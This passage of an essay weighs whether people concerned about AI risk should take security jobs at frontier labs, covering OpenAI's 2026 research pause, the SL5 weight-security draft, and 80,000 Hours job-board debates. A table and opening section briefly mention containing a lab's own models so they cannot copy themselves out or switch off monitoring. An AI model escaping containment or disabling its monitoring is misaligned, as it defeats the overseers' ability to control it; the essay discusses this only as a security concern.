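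OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes what happened to the research. Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research computers in any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, many of the jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covered. OpenAI said the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

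These figures overstate the burden of guarding weights from thieves, because OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models and spent part of the delay gathering evidence that they would behave as intended. But much of the engineering overlaps. A lab would isolate jobs, cut connections to the internet and remove unneeded privileges for either purpose. The episode also suggests that security is much more disruptive when a lab adds it in a hurry to research already under way, although such delays may not slow the lab down overall.

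### What the SL5 standard adds

Labs are a long way from stopping the strongest states. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. Anthropic said in February 2026 that defending against states with new chains of zero-days would take more investment than it had yet made. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the security of the weights a condition for developing a model further once it passes certain danger thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, the framework now calls for SL2 in cases of possible misuse, with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if it at least matches what other companies give similar models.

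The SL5 standard is a plan for closing the gap. About 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, worked on the technical side. The acknowledgments include the deputy head of security at Anthropic and the head of security at OpenAI, though this doesn't imply that they endorse the standard. The March 2026 version is a first draft (version 0.1) and covers only measures that take years to prepare.

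Thiergart and colleagues propose two barriers, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network, where researchers do most of their work. Inside it are small "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the few systems that must read them directly. Training and running the model both happen in an enclave. Only code that someone has tested and signed can run there, and researchers may not write and run code interactively. When a model designs its own experiments, the resulting code runs on restricted machines outside the enclave, so researchers can still experiment quickly if they don't need access to the weights.

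Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so a thief who takes over all the software inside still can't send data out any faster, even if nobody notices the intrusion. The draft doesn't specify the rate. According to the draft, the method works only if the weights are much larger than the answers that need to leave. A public service would send out too much data to meet that condition, but this network doesn't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind labs that are close to automating their own research, whose models would be worth more inside the company than on sale.

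Even then, a cap of 10 kilobytes per second, the slowest rate in the table above, would let an enclave send out only about 2,500 tokens a second for all of the lab's automated researchers together. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less. The enclave could discard a model's working notes and release only its conclusions. Or the strong model could write a short plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside the enclave could carry it out.

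Each enclave has to fit in one building. Enclaves in different places are not allowed to share a network connection, and any transfer over the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several data centres, at least in the way labs do it now. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead train separately, with someone carrying the updates between them once a day.

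The buildings themselves follow American rules for rooms where officials handle top-secret intelligence:

- Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell, normally without windows.
- People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Phones and other wireless devices stay outside, along with cameras and microphones.
- Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that all computers give off, from which a spy nearby could work out what they are doing. The racks that hold the weights have their own shielding, which cuts the power of a signal to about one ten-billionth.
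- Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

Thiergart pointed out in 2025 that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The draft therefore allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the outer network over encrypted links if they meet the same building rules. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even this would withstand an attack by a state.

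Much of this can't be added late. A builder can't easily wrap a working data centre in a continuous metal shell or give it a separate, filtered power supply. Chips are even harder to change, because the features that would let a chip hide the weights from the rest of the machine take years to develop and have to be in the design before the manufacturer sends it for production. A lab that asks for them after the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. To have that option in 2028, a lab has to start talking to chip makers and builders well before it knows whether it will need SL5.

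Vetting also takes time to build up, and it is the part a lab is least able to do alone. Thiergart and colleagues model their background questionnaire on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and want labs to repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. Staff at the upper levels would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the top would accept restrictions even after leaving. But a private employer can't search intelligence files, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor its staff. The draft treats private vetting as inherently limited and leaves open whether any lab could reach SL5 without government help.

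## The case that security jobs are an exception

Someone can think that OpenAI is reckless and still want good people to protect its model weights. The clearest defence of that position dates from July 2024, when people worried about AI were arguing over whether to encourage anyone to work at OpenAI.

### The 2024 decision on OpenAI's vacancies

That spring, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power but reportedly never provided it. According to 80,000 Hours, the company then dissolved the team. Until May, OpenAI had also used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company.

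80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on the problems it considers most pressing. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024), the pen name of Raymond Arnold, asked it to drop the company entirely. Arnold found the argument for keeping security roles somewhat plausible but wanted them removed too. In reply, Conor Barnes, who runs the board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative. Barnes also no longer felt confident that the company would put safety first. Over the previous month, the board had already dropped OpenAI roles only loosely connected to safety. The OpenAI roles it still listed were in information security and direct safety work, and made up a small share of the company's vacancies.

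Barnes defended safety research and security jobs on different grounds. Safety researchers at OpenAI, Barnes argued, might do very important work even if they had little political power and their work came second to capability work. The defence of security jobs applied even to a company that was certainly reckless, because such a company would still not want its models to leak to competitors, and the world is better off if they don't.

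80,000 Hours has since become more critical of the labs but has kept the exception. In *Anthropic*, its job board's page on that company, 80,000 Hours accuses the frontier companies of "gambling with our future" by rushing to build AI that improves itself. It still recommends safety and security roles there, but tells readers to take a safety role only if they have a confident case for its impact and have tested that case on other people. In November 2026 it listed 39 roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all under the label "AI safety, policy & security roles only".

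The board has also become more selective overall. In July 2026 it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because its manager had concluded that jobs dealing with very powerful AI now mattered far more (80,000 Hours, *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026).

80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* recommends almost no roles at the company, but says that safety and security work there could be extremely important if OpenAI builds human-level general AI within the next decade. On this view, the need for competent people to guard a lab's models grows as the models become more dangerous, which is another reason to treat security jobs as an exception.

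### The argument in steps

Barnes made the security argument in a few sentences. With one point added, about how easily people can tell whether the work succeeds, it runs like this:

1. Keeping weights from thieves doesn't make the model more able.
2. Even a reckless company wants to keep its weights, and the public is better off if it does.
3. A security engineer can therefore do good at a company with a poor safety culture.
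4. It is easier to tell whether security work has succeeded than whether alignment research has.

In terms of the inequality Δp × H > A, the first claim is that A, the harm from acceleration, is small. The second includes the claim that H, the harm from a theft, is large. The other two are reasons to expect a new employee to reduce the chance of a theft.

### Security leaves the model as it was

The main reason for treating security as distinct from capability work, though the same company pays for both, is that even perfect security work does not improve the model. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work if speeding up AI is one of its primary effects. That would be hard to say of an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network.

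Good security might even slow the field down, because a theft gives a second developer a frontier model to study and build on. 80,000 Hours mentions leaks as one way progress at one company can speed up others, and thinks some of the roles it recommends could reduce acceleration.

This seems right about the model the engineer is guarding, but the objection to lab jobs is mostly about the next model. A lab with good security may find it easier to attract investors, or may meet the conditions it has set itself for training a stronger model. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of extracts from earlier podcast interviews, Anthropic's head of training, Nick Joseph, says that the company's frontier safety policy ties its commercial success to its safeguards. If Joseph is right, an engineer who builds one of those safeguards also removes an obstacle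 to the next model, so security work might noticeably advance capabilities indirectly, even though its direct effect on them is close to zero.

### The company and the public both want the weights kept safe

Safety-minded employees often have to ask a company to act against its own interests, for example by delaying a profitable release. A security engineer has an advantage because the company already wants to prevent the theft of a model that was very expensive to build.

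The company and the public both benefit from preventing theft, but the public has more at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $100 billion, and that a new $200 million control would make the theft one percentage point less likely. On average, the control would save the company $100 million and everyone else $1 billion. A purely selfish company wouldn't buy it, because it costs more than the company would save. Such a company will therefore buy some security, but much less than the public needs.

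The company may also worry about the wrong thieves. Barnes's example was competitors, who could take its customers. A terrorist group that quietly ran a stolen model might never reduce the company's sales, so a company that thought only about revenue would have little reason to spend money stopping it. A company that plans to publish its weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, has no commercial reason to guard them for long.

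Barnes's version of the argument has an advantage over Holden Karnofsky's because it doesn't depend on the company being good. Karnofsky, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, says in 80,000 Hours' collection that in almost every story in which the future goes well, nobody evil steals the weights. Part of the reasoning is that people with good values should control the most powerful systems, which won't persuade anyone who thinks the labs' leaders are no better than the thieves. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he isn't neutral on that point.) But the company keeps its own copy after a theft, so the model then has two dangerous owners instead of one, which is worse even if the company is bad. The main people who could disagree are those who most fear one company having too much power, since they might welcome a rival with the same model.

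Security also appeals to people who agree on little else about AI. Podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested to Tantum Collins, who has worked on AI policy at the White House and DeepMind, that both national security officials and people worried about extinction should want very strong security at frontier labs. Wiblin guessed that most others would be neutral at worst, and Collins agreed. Their agreement isn't much evidence of what everyone else thinks, and supporters of open-weight models would surely object to some of the measures. But the point is useful to someone unsure which danger from AI is greatest, because stopping a theft helps whether the main danger is misuse by terrorists, a hostile state, or a badly aligned model in careless hands.

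### A poor safety culture matters less, but it still matters

This is the weakest part of the argument, because a company that wants to protect its weights may not accept the measures required.

The superalignment team is an example of what can go wrong for safety researchers at a company with other priorities. They can't run their experiments if the company withholds computing power. A security engineer seems less exposed, because the chief executive doesn't need persuading that the weights are worth protecting. But the engineer still has to persuade the company to accept slower research, fewer people with access, and many annoyed colleagues.

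Nova DasSarma, who has worked on security at Anthropic, gives an example in the same collection. Attackers had found a way to take over phones through Apple's iMessage without the owner touching anything, by building a working computer out of an image-compression format once used in photocopiers. DasSarma says an organisation could have protected itself by giving phones access to almost nothing or by having no phones. Either is very difficult for an organisation above a certain size unless it has a very strong security mindset.

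A company can have that mindset and a poor safety culture at the same time. Plenty of banks and arms manufacturers guard their secrets well without worrying much about their effect on the world. But a reckless AI lab is usually reckless because it's in a hurry, so it will resist the controls that take the most time. It will give everyone a physical login key, but it is much less likely to make researchers wait for someone to check and sign every line of code that touches the weights. The case for an exception therefore seems strong for defences against criminals and casual insiders, but much weaker for defences against the strongest states.

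OpenAI delayed its own research in August 2026, which is some evidence against this pessimism. But it did so only in response to the Hugging Face break-in, and theft was not the main concern.

So a security engineer does depend on the lab's culture, though arguably less than a safety researcher does. Someone with an offer could learn a lot by asking when the security team last blocked something the research team wanted, and what happened next.

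### Success is easier to recognise, up to a point

An engineer who revokes an old account can check that it no longer opens the weights. A lab can pay outsiders to attack a system, fix the flaws they find, and invite them back to try again. Alignment researchers, by contrast, have no agreed test of whether a method that works on today's models will work on a much more capable one. Karnofsky adds that security is a relatively mature field, so people can learn it elsewhere and apply it to AI.

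For example, when Raemon asked what would make the board stop listing an OpenAI safety team, Barnes named two signs: the team publishes no relevant safety research for about a year, or OpenAI changes the team's stated goal to put less weight on safety. Both are sensible, but they only show whether the team is still doing roughly what it says it does, and a team could publish constantly without making the next model any safer.

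Security's advantage over alignment is smaller when judging whether a lab has kept its weights from being stolen. Individual protections are easy to test, but a year without a known theft might mean that security was good, that detection was bad, or that nobody capable tried. Security still has an advantage, because a tested protection is useful even if nobody can measure the lab's overall security. But a security engineer may never find out whether their work mattered.

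### A slowdown needs secure weights

Many people who object to lab jobs want AI development to slow down or stop. That gives them their own reason to care about security, because the theft of a frontier model may end a slowdown.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a model called Mythos was too dangerous to release. The company said Mythos had found ways to break into every major operating system and web browser, and it gave a few partners access so they could start repairing the flaws. Eight weeks later Anthropic released a public version, called Fable, and within days the US government forced the company to switch it off, according to 80,000 Hours. People dispute how dangerous Fable was, but the company's delay and the government's order both relied on Anthropic having the only copies. If someone had stolen the weights in April, they would have had the model while the partners were still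 repairing the flaws.

A leading lab that wants to be careful faces the same problem. Suppose it is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend six of those months testing its best model before it trains a stronger one. If the rival steals the model on the first day, most of the lead is gone. The lab can finish its tests and risk falling behind, or cut them short. Karnofsky argues that security that delays a thief by even a few months can be valuable, because by then the lab may have a better model or have learned what it needed to know.

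80,000 Hours argues that countries will struggle to agree on an international pause in AI development unless they can secure AI systems and check independently what everyone is building and running. If neither the United States nor China can tell whether the other has stopped, both have a reason to carry on. This is a good argument for security work in general, but much of the work it supports isn't done at labs, such as tracking advanced chips, designing hardware that reveals tampering, and finding ways to inspect a training run without exposing its secrets. The lab's own security staff matter for the narrower reason that a pause leaves the most capable models in storage, where a country or group outside the agreement could steal one and develop it further.

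Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether anyone should train these models if nobody can protect them. Karnofsky replied that refusing to train isn't much of a plan unless the whole world agrees to it permanently. DasSarma is more sympathetic to the idea, and thinks the difficulty of protecting such models is a reason not to want to build them. But people find powerful models alluring and build them anyway, so DasSarma would rather have defences ready.

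Wiblin also worried that even a huge effort might only raise the price of a theft to $1 billion, which a state could easily pay. RAND gives its most capable attackers the same budget. Karnofsky answered that operations this difficult often go wrong, and that a state might hesitate if it risked getting caught and punished. He also expects better security to reduce false comfort rather than create it, because a lab full of excellent security people who all say that the model isn't safe would be alarming. That seems plausible inside the company, but it's less reassuring for the public, since labs disclose so little of what their security staff find.

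By this argument, slowing down requires good security, but good security doesn't make a lab slow down. A lab with well-guarded weights can take more time for testing, or it can protect its lead and race ahead. People who think a slowdown is likely, or who are working to bring one about, should give the argument a lot of weight. People who think the labs will race whatever happens should give it much less, and rely instead on Barnes's simpler point about leaks.

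### Which jobs the exception covers

"Security" covers a wide range of work at a company with thousands of employees and many customers. The argument for treating security jobs as an exception fits some of that work much better than the rest.

| Work | What it achieves | How well the argument fits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to the weights, limiting egress, securing the chips that run the model | Thieves find it harder to copy the model | Very well; this is the core case |
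| Containing the lab's own models | A model can't copy itself out or switch off its monitoring | Well, though it may also let the lab use stronger models sooner |
| Securing logins, cloud accounts and code | Attackers lose common ways in | Well if those systems lead to the weights |
| Protecting customers' accounts and data | Customers trust the product | Poorly; much of the benefit is commercial |
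| General office IT security | Staff can work with fewer interruptions | Poorly, unless an attacker could use the office systems to reach the weights |

80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction in its guide to AI security careers. It says many jobs in the field look more like "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools", and that these are useful but much less neglected and not its focus. Product security is the clearest example of a job the argument doesn't cover. Keeping customers' data private is good, but it also helps the company sell its models, which brings in money to train the next one.

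A job title alone doesn't show whether a security engineer would help protect the weights. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, which takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers organisation, advertised a post for a senior software security engineer at Anthropic, paying $320,000 to $405,000. The engineer would build systems for logging in, storing passwords and keys, and securing cloud services. The job is close to the core case only if those systems control who can reach the weights, rather than mostly serving the company's ordinary software. The board labelled the post "Direct high impact on an important cause", and it gave the same label to a post for a data centre security engineer at OpenAI, where the link to the weights is easier to see.

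An applicant can ask which systems the job protects and what a thief could reach by breaking into them, and it's worth asking again after joining. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies nudging people who applied for risk-reducing roles towards other roles during hiring, and advises employees to notice if their work changes. For example, an engineer hired to guard the weights might spend their second year filling in security questionnaires for corporate customers.

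## The case against making an exception

A person can want a lab's weights kept safe and still refuse to help the lab guard them. Some people refuse to put pressure on the company. Others think that anyone who joins makes the lab look more respectable than it deserves, or that a flat rule against joining works better than letting people find exceptions for themselves. People often make these arguments together, but the arguments have different weaknesses.

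### Refusing to help as a form of pressure

Arnold, writing as Raemon, wanted even the security jobs delisted because he thought OpenAI had exploited effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours grew out of, whose members try to do as much good as they can. He argued that the movement should stop doing the company favours and "apply pressure" by default, and that if OpenAI wanted good security people, it should find them itself.

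Arnold admitted having no "slam dunk argument" for this. When Barnes defended the security listings, Arnold called the position reasonable, disagreed weakly, and said the reasons weren't worth going into. Arnold was also arguing about what a job board should advertise, and thought it might still make sense for some individuals to work at OpenAI. So someone who already has an offer could agree with Arnold and still accept it.

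Ideally, a boycott would cost the company money without making the weights easier to steal. A company that gets no recruits from a sympathetic job board can pay a recruiter or offer higher salaries, and may end up with staff who are just as good. But this costs it very little. Even if a boycott doubled a senior security engineer's salary, the increase would be less than 0.01% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

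If the boycott is strong enough that the company can't find good security staff, the public bears most of the expected loss, which wouldn't be true of a boycott of the sales team. In the earlier invented example, a theft costs the company $10 billion and everyone else $100 billion. If an unfilled job makes the theft a tenth of a percentage point more likely, the company's expected loss is $10 million and everyone else's is $100 million.

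Ben Millwood, who commented on the post, asked how much leverage the movement had and doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry about a job board. Arnold basically agreed that it had none. OpenAI could also do little to end the boycott, because Arnold no longer trusted its promises and thought that most of the actions it might take, such as setting up another safety team, were too easy to fake. The departure of its chief executive, Sam Altman, would have made a difference, but Arnold called that a non-starter. A boycott aimed only at security could include a demand that a company might meet, such as publishing the results of outside break-in tests, but Arnold didn't propose one.

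In the same thread, Geoffrey Miller argued for treating work in the AI industry as shameful, so that labs find it harder to raise money and hire. This pressure wouldn't depend on OpenAI caring about a job board. Miller argued that it only works if the people doing the shaming are "crystal clear" that they can't endorse building general AI, and that advertising a few approved jobs makes the message less clear. This is a better argument, since many small refusals can add up to a bad reputation. But it doesn't show that the stigma has to cover security, since people can despise an oil company and still be glad that its refinery has a fire brigade.

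Removing a security listing may also do more harm than removing a research one. Another commenter, Elizabeth, argued that anyone capable of useful safety research at OpenAI has already heard of the company and doesn't need a job board to find it. But Elizabeth excluded information security from this argument, because someone skilled in it might never think of applying to OpenAI. If so, security listings are the most likely to bring in someone who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

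### Making the company look respectable

Arnold cared less about changing OpenAI's policies than about how the listings affected the movement's thinking. A safety job at a lab might do little for safety while persuading everyone, including the person who takes it, that the lab is behaving responsibly.

Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, applies this to safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Remmelt argues that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and market its products. Remmelt doesn't discuss guarding weights, but the argument extends to it easily. A lab looks like a safer place to keep weights when the people guarding them are known to fear AI. On this view, every employee has to do enough good to make up for the standing they lend the company.

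People outside the labs have had the same worry. In 2026 Anthropic invited religious thinkers to confidential meetings about the moral character of its models, and Luke Burgis, a Catholic writer, refused to go. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers defecting from their own companies?"), a 2026 post on the Chinese blog 不懂经, reports that he suspected the company wanted moral credibility for a direction it had already chosen, rather than help in choosing one. Several attendees left without knowing how their views would affect the company's decisions. A security engineer is in a better position than they were, because the engineer can change the company's security.

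A job board also lends its reputation to the employers it lists. In the thread under Raemon's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would take a listing as approval of the employer despite any disclaimer, and suggested a separate section for jobs at employers the board didn't endorse. Elizabeth thought no disclaimer would help. She thought a warning might even make the job look more important, because readers might assume the board had a strong reason to advertise something so dangerous. Barnes rewrote the notice on OpenAI's listings twice that summer. By August it no longer said the board recommended particular positions there, only that it posted them, and it pointed readers to concerns about doing harm.

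Jeff Kaufman replied that the board endorses roles rather than organisations, and that a very harmful organisation can still have a job in which the right person does a great deal of good. Even Habryka, a harsh critic of OpenAI who runs the forum LessWrong, made that distinction for security. Habryka's draft label for the board compared working at OpenAI to working at a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does. The label advised against every OpenAI role outside computer security and safety, calling those other roles "substantially harmful under most circumstances".

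The debt can go into the earlier inequality as another cost. If L is the harm done by making the company look better, the job reduces risk on balance if

Δp × H > A + L

In the earlier example, the more useful security engineer prevented ten units of expected harm and caused two through acceleration, so L would have to exceed eight units for the job to do more harm than good. None of these critics tries to estimate L. It is probably small for an engineer whose name never appears in public and larger for a well-known critic of the labs who joins one. It may be larger still for a job board that sends dozens of people to the same company. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to advertising the jobs than to taking one.

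Remmelt would accept worse staff at the labs to get a clearer signal. "I’d rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs", Remmelt wrote, than have the movement go on recommending talented idealists. That makes some sense for capability work, where less talented people would presumably make slower progress, but it is an odd preference for the people who guard the weights.

Complicity is a more serious problem when an employee can't speak freely. OpenAI's old agreements, which stopped departing staff from criticising it, would have made it hard for a former security engineer to tell the public that the weights were badly guarded. The company could have kept benefiting from the engineer's reputation while the engineer stayed silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in 2024, without knowing whether he would keep his shares,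 though he eventually did. This is a reason for anyone considering a security job to read the exit terms before joining.

Some people think it's wrong to work for a company that is endangering everyone, no matter how much good the job does. A night watchman at an illegal explosives factory, for example, protects the explosives from thieves but also helps the factory stay in business. On the strict view, he should quit and call the police, even though the explosives would be easier to steal until the police arrived. Evidence about thefts or hiring can't refute this view. Arnold didn't hold it, wishing that "don't work with companies causing great harm" were a simple rule to follow but accepting that some good people may have to break it.

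### Rogero's blanket rule

Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of AI, and calls the advice never to join a lab "a very strong default". That leaves room for exceptions, but the essay gives none and doesn't discuss security jobs. Whether the advice should cover those jobs depends on which of the reasons for it still apply to an engineer who guards model weights.

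One argument against making an exception is that working at a lab can distort judgement. Rogero argues that labs are under so much pressure to advance that it can affect everything their employees think, do and say. Former employees describe something similar. According to 不懂经, Jeff Wu, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, said that Anthropic relies on a story in which its competitors are evil: OpenAI and China are irresponsible, so Anthropic has to push the race forward. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

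Security staff may be more open to this story than most, because imagining what a hostile state might do is their job. Someone who plans every day against Chinese intelligence may find it hard to judge calmly whether the lab has to stay ahead of China. Security staff may also get used to waiving a control whenever a launch is due. An engineer who believes everything the chief executive says can still revoke an old account properly, and an outside tester can check that it was done. Distorted judgement does more damage to decisions that are hard to check, such as which protection can wait until next year and when to warn outsiders.

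Rogero's complaint that safety research helps labs build larger models doesn't obviously apply to security. Safety research on supervising very capable models, for instance, depends on building AI that matches or beats human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Even a test for dangerous abilities gives engineers a score to improve. Protecting model weights has no such direct use, though it might help a lab scale up in other ways.

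Rogero also doubts that one more alignment researcher would improve the odds much, since no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people. But security can be useful long before it is complete. A lab that couldn't stop a top-priority state operation might still stop a criminal gang.

Rogero also argues against joining a lab in order to blow the whistle. Labs keep their most important information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and evidence that alarms an insider may not convince anyone else. Security is a partial exception because people who manage access and read the logs may see things that other junior staff don't. Outsiders can also easily understand a broken promise about who can access the weights, though a security engineer would still get only one chance to report it.

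Some engineers argue that they may as well take a lab job because somebody equally good would take it otherwise. Rogero answers that it would be uncomfortable if humanity's future depended on "my not being too good at my job". This is a good reply to someone who plans to train models, but less so to a security engineer, who can try to be as good as possible.

Rogero would rather see people go into policy and technical governance, and includes RAND in a list of places to apply. Security specialists could do that too, and RAND's security levels have arguably influenced every lab at once. But labs still need someone inside to do things a report can't, such as revoking access.

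A separate argument for a blanket rule is that people are bad at judging exceptions when the job is interesting and pays extremely well. The history of 80,000 Hours' job board gives this some support. Remmelt complained that it advertised product engineering, prompt engineering and IT support at labs, all of which help the labs grow commercially. Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours in February 2024 that even a non-safety role at a lab could be the best career step for some readers. By July the board had cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. The earlier exception may have been too wide, and the current one could be as well.

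Whether that justifies a rule depends on how often people get it wrong and how much the right jobs achieve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people take security jobs at labs. Six protect the weights, and each prevents a net eight units of harm. The other four drift into work that mainly helps the product, and each does two units of harm. Keeping all ten out would avoid the eight units of harm done by the four, but the 48 units that the six would have prevented would then occur. The rule would be justified only if more than eight of the ten drifted. But if each useful job prevented only one unit, four drifters would be enough to justify it. Someone who thinks a single security employee prevents little harm therefore has a good reason to side with Rogero, even without accepting that the work is harmful in itself.

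### The resignations of 2026

Several people left labs with public warnings in 2026, but none of the best-known cases involved a security job, so they may be weak evidence for applying the blanket rule to security work.

Coxon's resignation thread, posted on 8 September, had the widest reach. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted it. Pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text, is plainly capability work, and Coxon had spent three years on it, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He addressed his closing appeal to lab researchers and didn't mention security staff.

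The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports Coxon's complaint that the labs' safety work is inadequate to the pressure around it. He didn't call the work fake. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". That should worry a security engineer, because a review that delays an experiment is an easy step to skip. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI.

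The others did work closer to safety. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, had led its Safeguards Research team. Sharma warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" and described how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users.

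David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had also written the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he blamed the company's culture of rushing from one launch to the next, which left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

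Robinson's complaint is the most relevant to security. He thinks labs should run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster, and he criticised the habit of releasing a product and then adding protections after problems are found. That habit is especially dangerous with weights, because a lab can't recall a stolen copy and fix it. This is a reason to doubt that a lab will listen to its security people, but it is also a reason for the lab to have more good ones.

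Kokotajlo's experience suggests the doubt is justified. He said OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone's concerns, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing. A security engineer who wants the company to delay a launch is in much the same position as Kokotajlo was.

People who agree about the danger differ on whether to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Both were still working at the company, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Staff can also apply pressure without leaving. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling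 for tools to slow down automated AI development.

Coxon's departure is nevertheless better evidence for pressure than anything in the 2024 thread. His post got more than 115 million views within about a day. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders sided with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, and that calls for a slowdown from the labs' own chief executives added to it.

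But people listened to Coxon because he had worked at both companies. If he had followed Rogero's advice from the start, he would have done no capability work, but he would also have had no resignation to announce. A security engineer who quietly never applies doesn't put comparable pressure on anyone. Coxon hopes American labs will agree with each other to slow down, and he says that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The labs would still have weights to guard under either measure.

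## Weighing a security job against a safety research job

Some people judge each security job by what the work does, which company it is for and who would be doing it, rather than exempting all security jobs from the objection to lab work or ruling them all out. Safety research is the other kind of lab job that people worried about AI usually consider, so anyone who judges jobs this way has to compare the two.

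### Role, company and person

80,000 Hours takes this position in its review of jobs at frontier companies, which it substantially updated in August 2024 after three surveys of people it regards as experts. Its verdict is "it's complicated". It thinks some of its readers would do more good at a frontier company than anywhere else, but that some jobs there might be extremely harmful.

For the first survey, 80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether someone who wants to reduce the danger from AI should take jobs that advance its capabilities. *Anonymous advice* prints the 11 answers it received, which also disagree. One expert thought that capability work mainly hastens the destruction of everything, which outweighs any side benefits. Another thought that the good from the skills a junior employee gains would probably outweigh the harm from their small contribution to capabilities. A third considered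 the line between capability work and safety work too fuzzy to guide most decisions. That last answer is a good reason to look at what a job involves rather than at its label, although the question wasn't about guarding weights.

80,000 Hours separates jobs aimed at the biggest risks from jobs that mainly help the company succeed. It puts security work, safety research and some governance work in the first group. It thinks people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer increases it overall.

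The choice of company matters more for jobs outside security. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to look at what a company has spent or given up for safety, because its staff are selected for believing in its decisions and will describe them too favorably. 80,000 Hours also looks for applicants who understand the risks, question the value of their own work, and could afford to quit.

80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is good however irresponsible their owner is, which comes close to exempting security work from the debate over joining a lab. A safety researcher has good reason to prefer the most careful lab, because people there are more likely to act on the results. But a security engineer might prevent more harm at a careless lab, if it lets them do the work, because a thief who wants a frontier model will probably target the lab with the weakest security.

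### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

The most detailed public example of this kind of reasoning comes from Joe Carlsmith, who took a job close to safety research. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, mostly studying the dangers of advanced AI. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave.

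In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimates a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building AI far smarter than people. He guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm, but calls this "not a decisive crux". He cares more about whether his own work there would do good.

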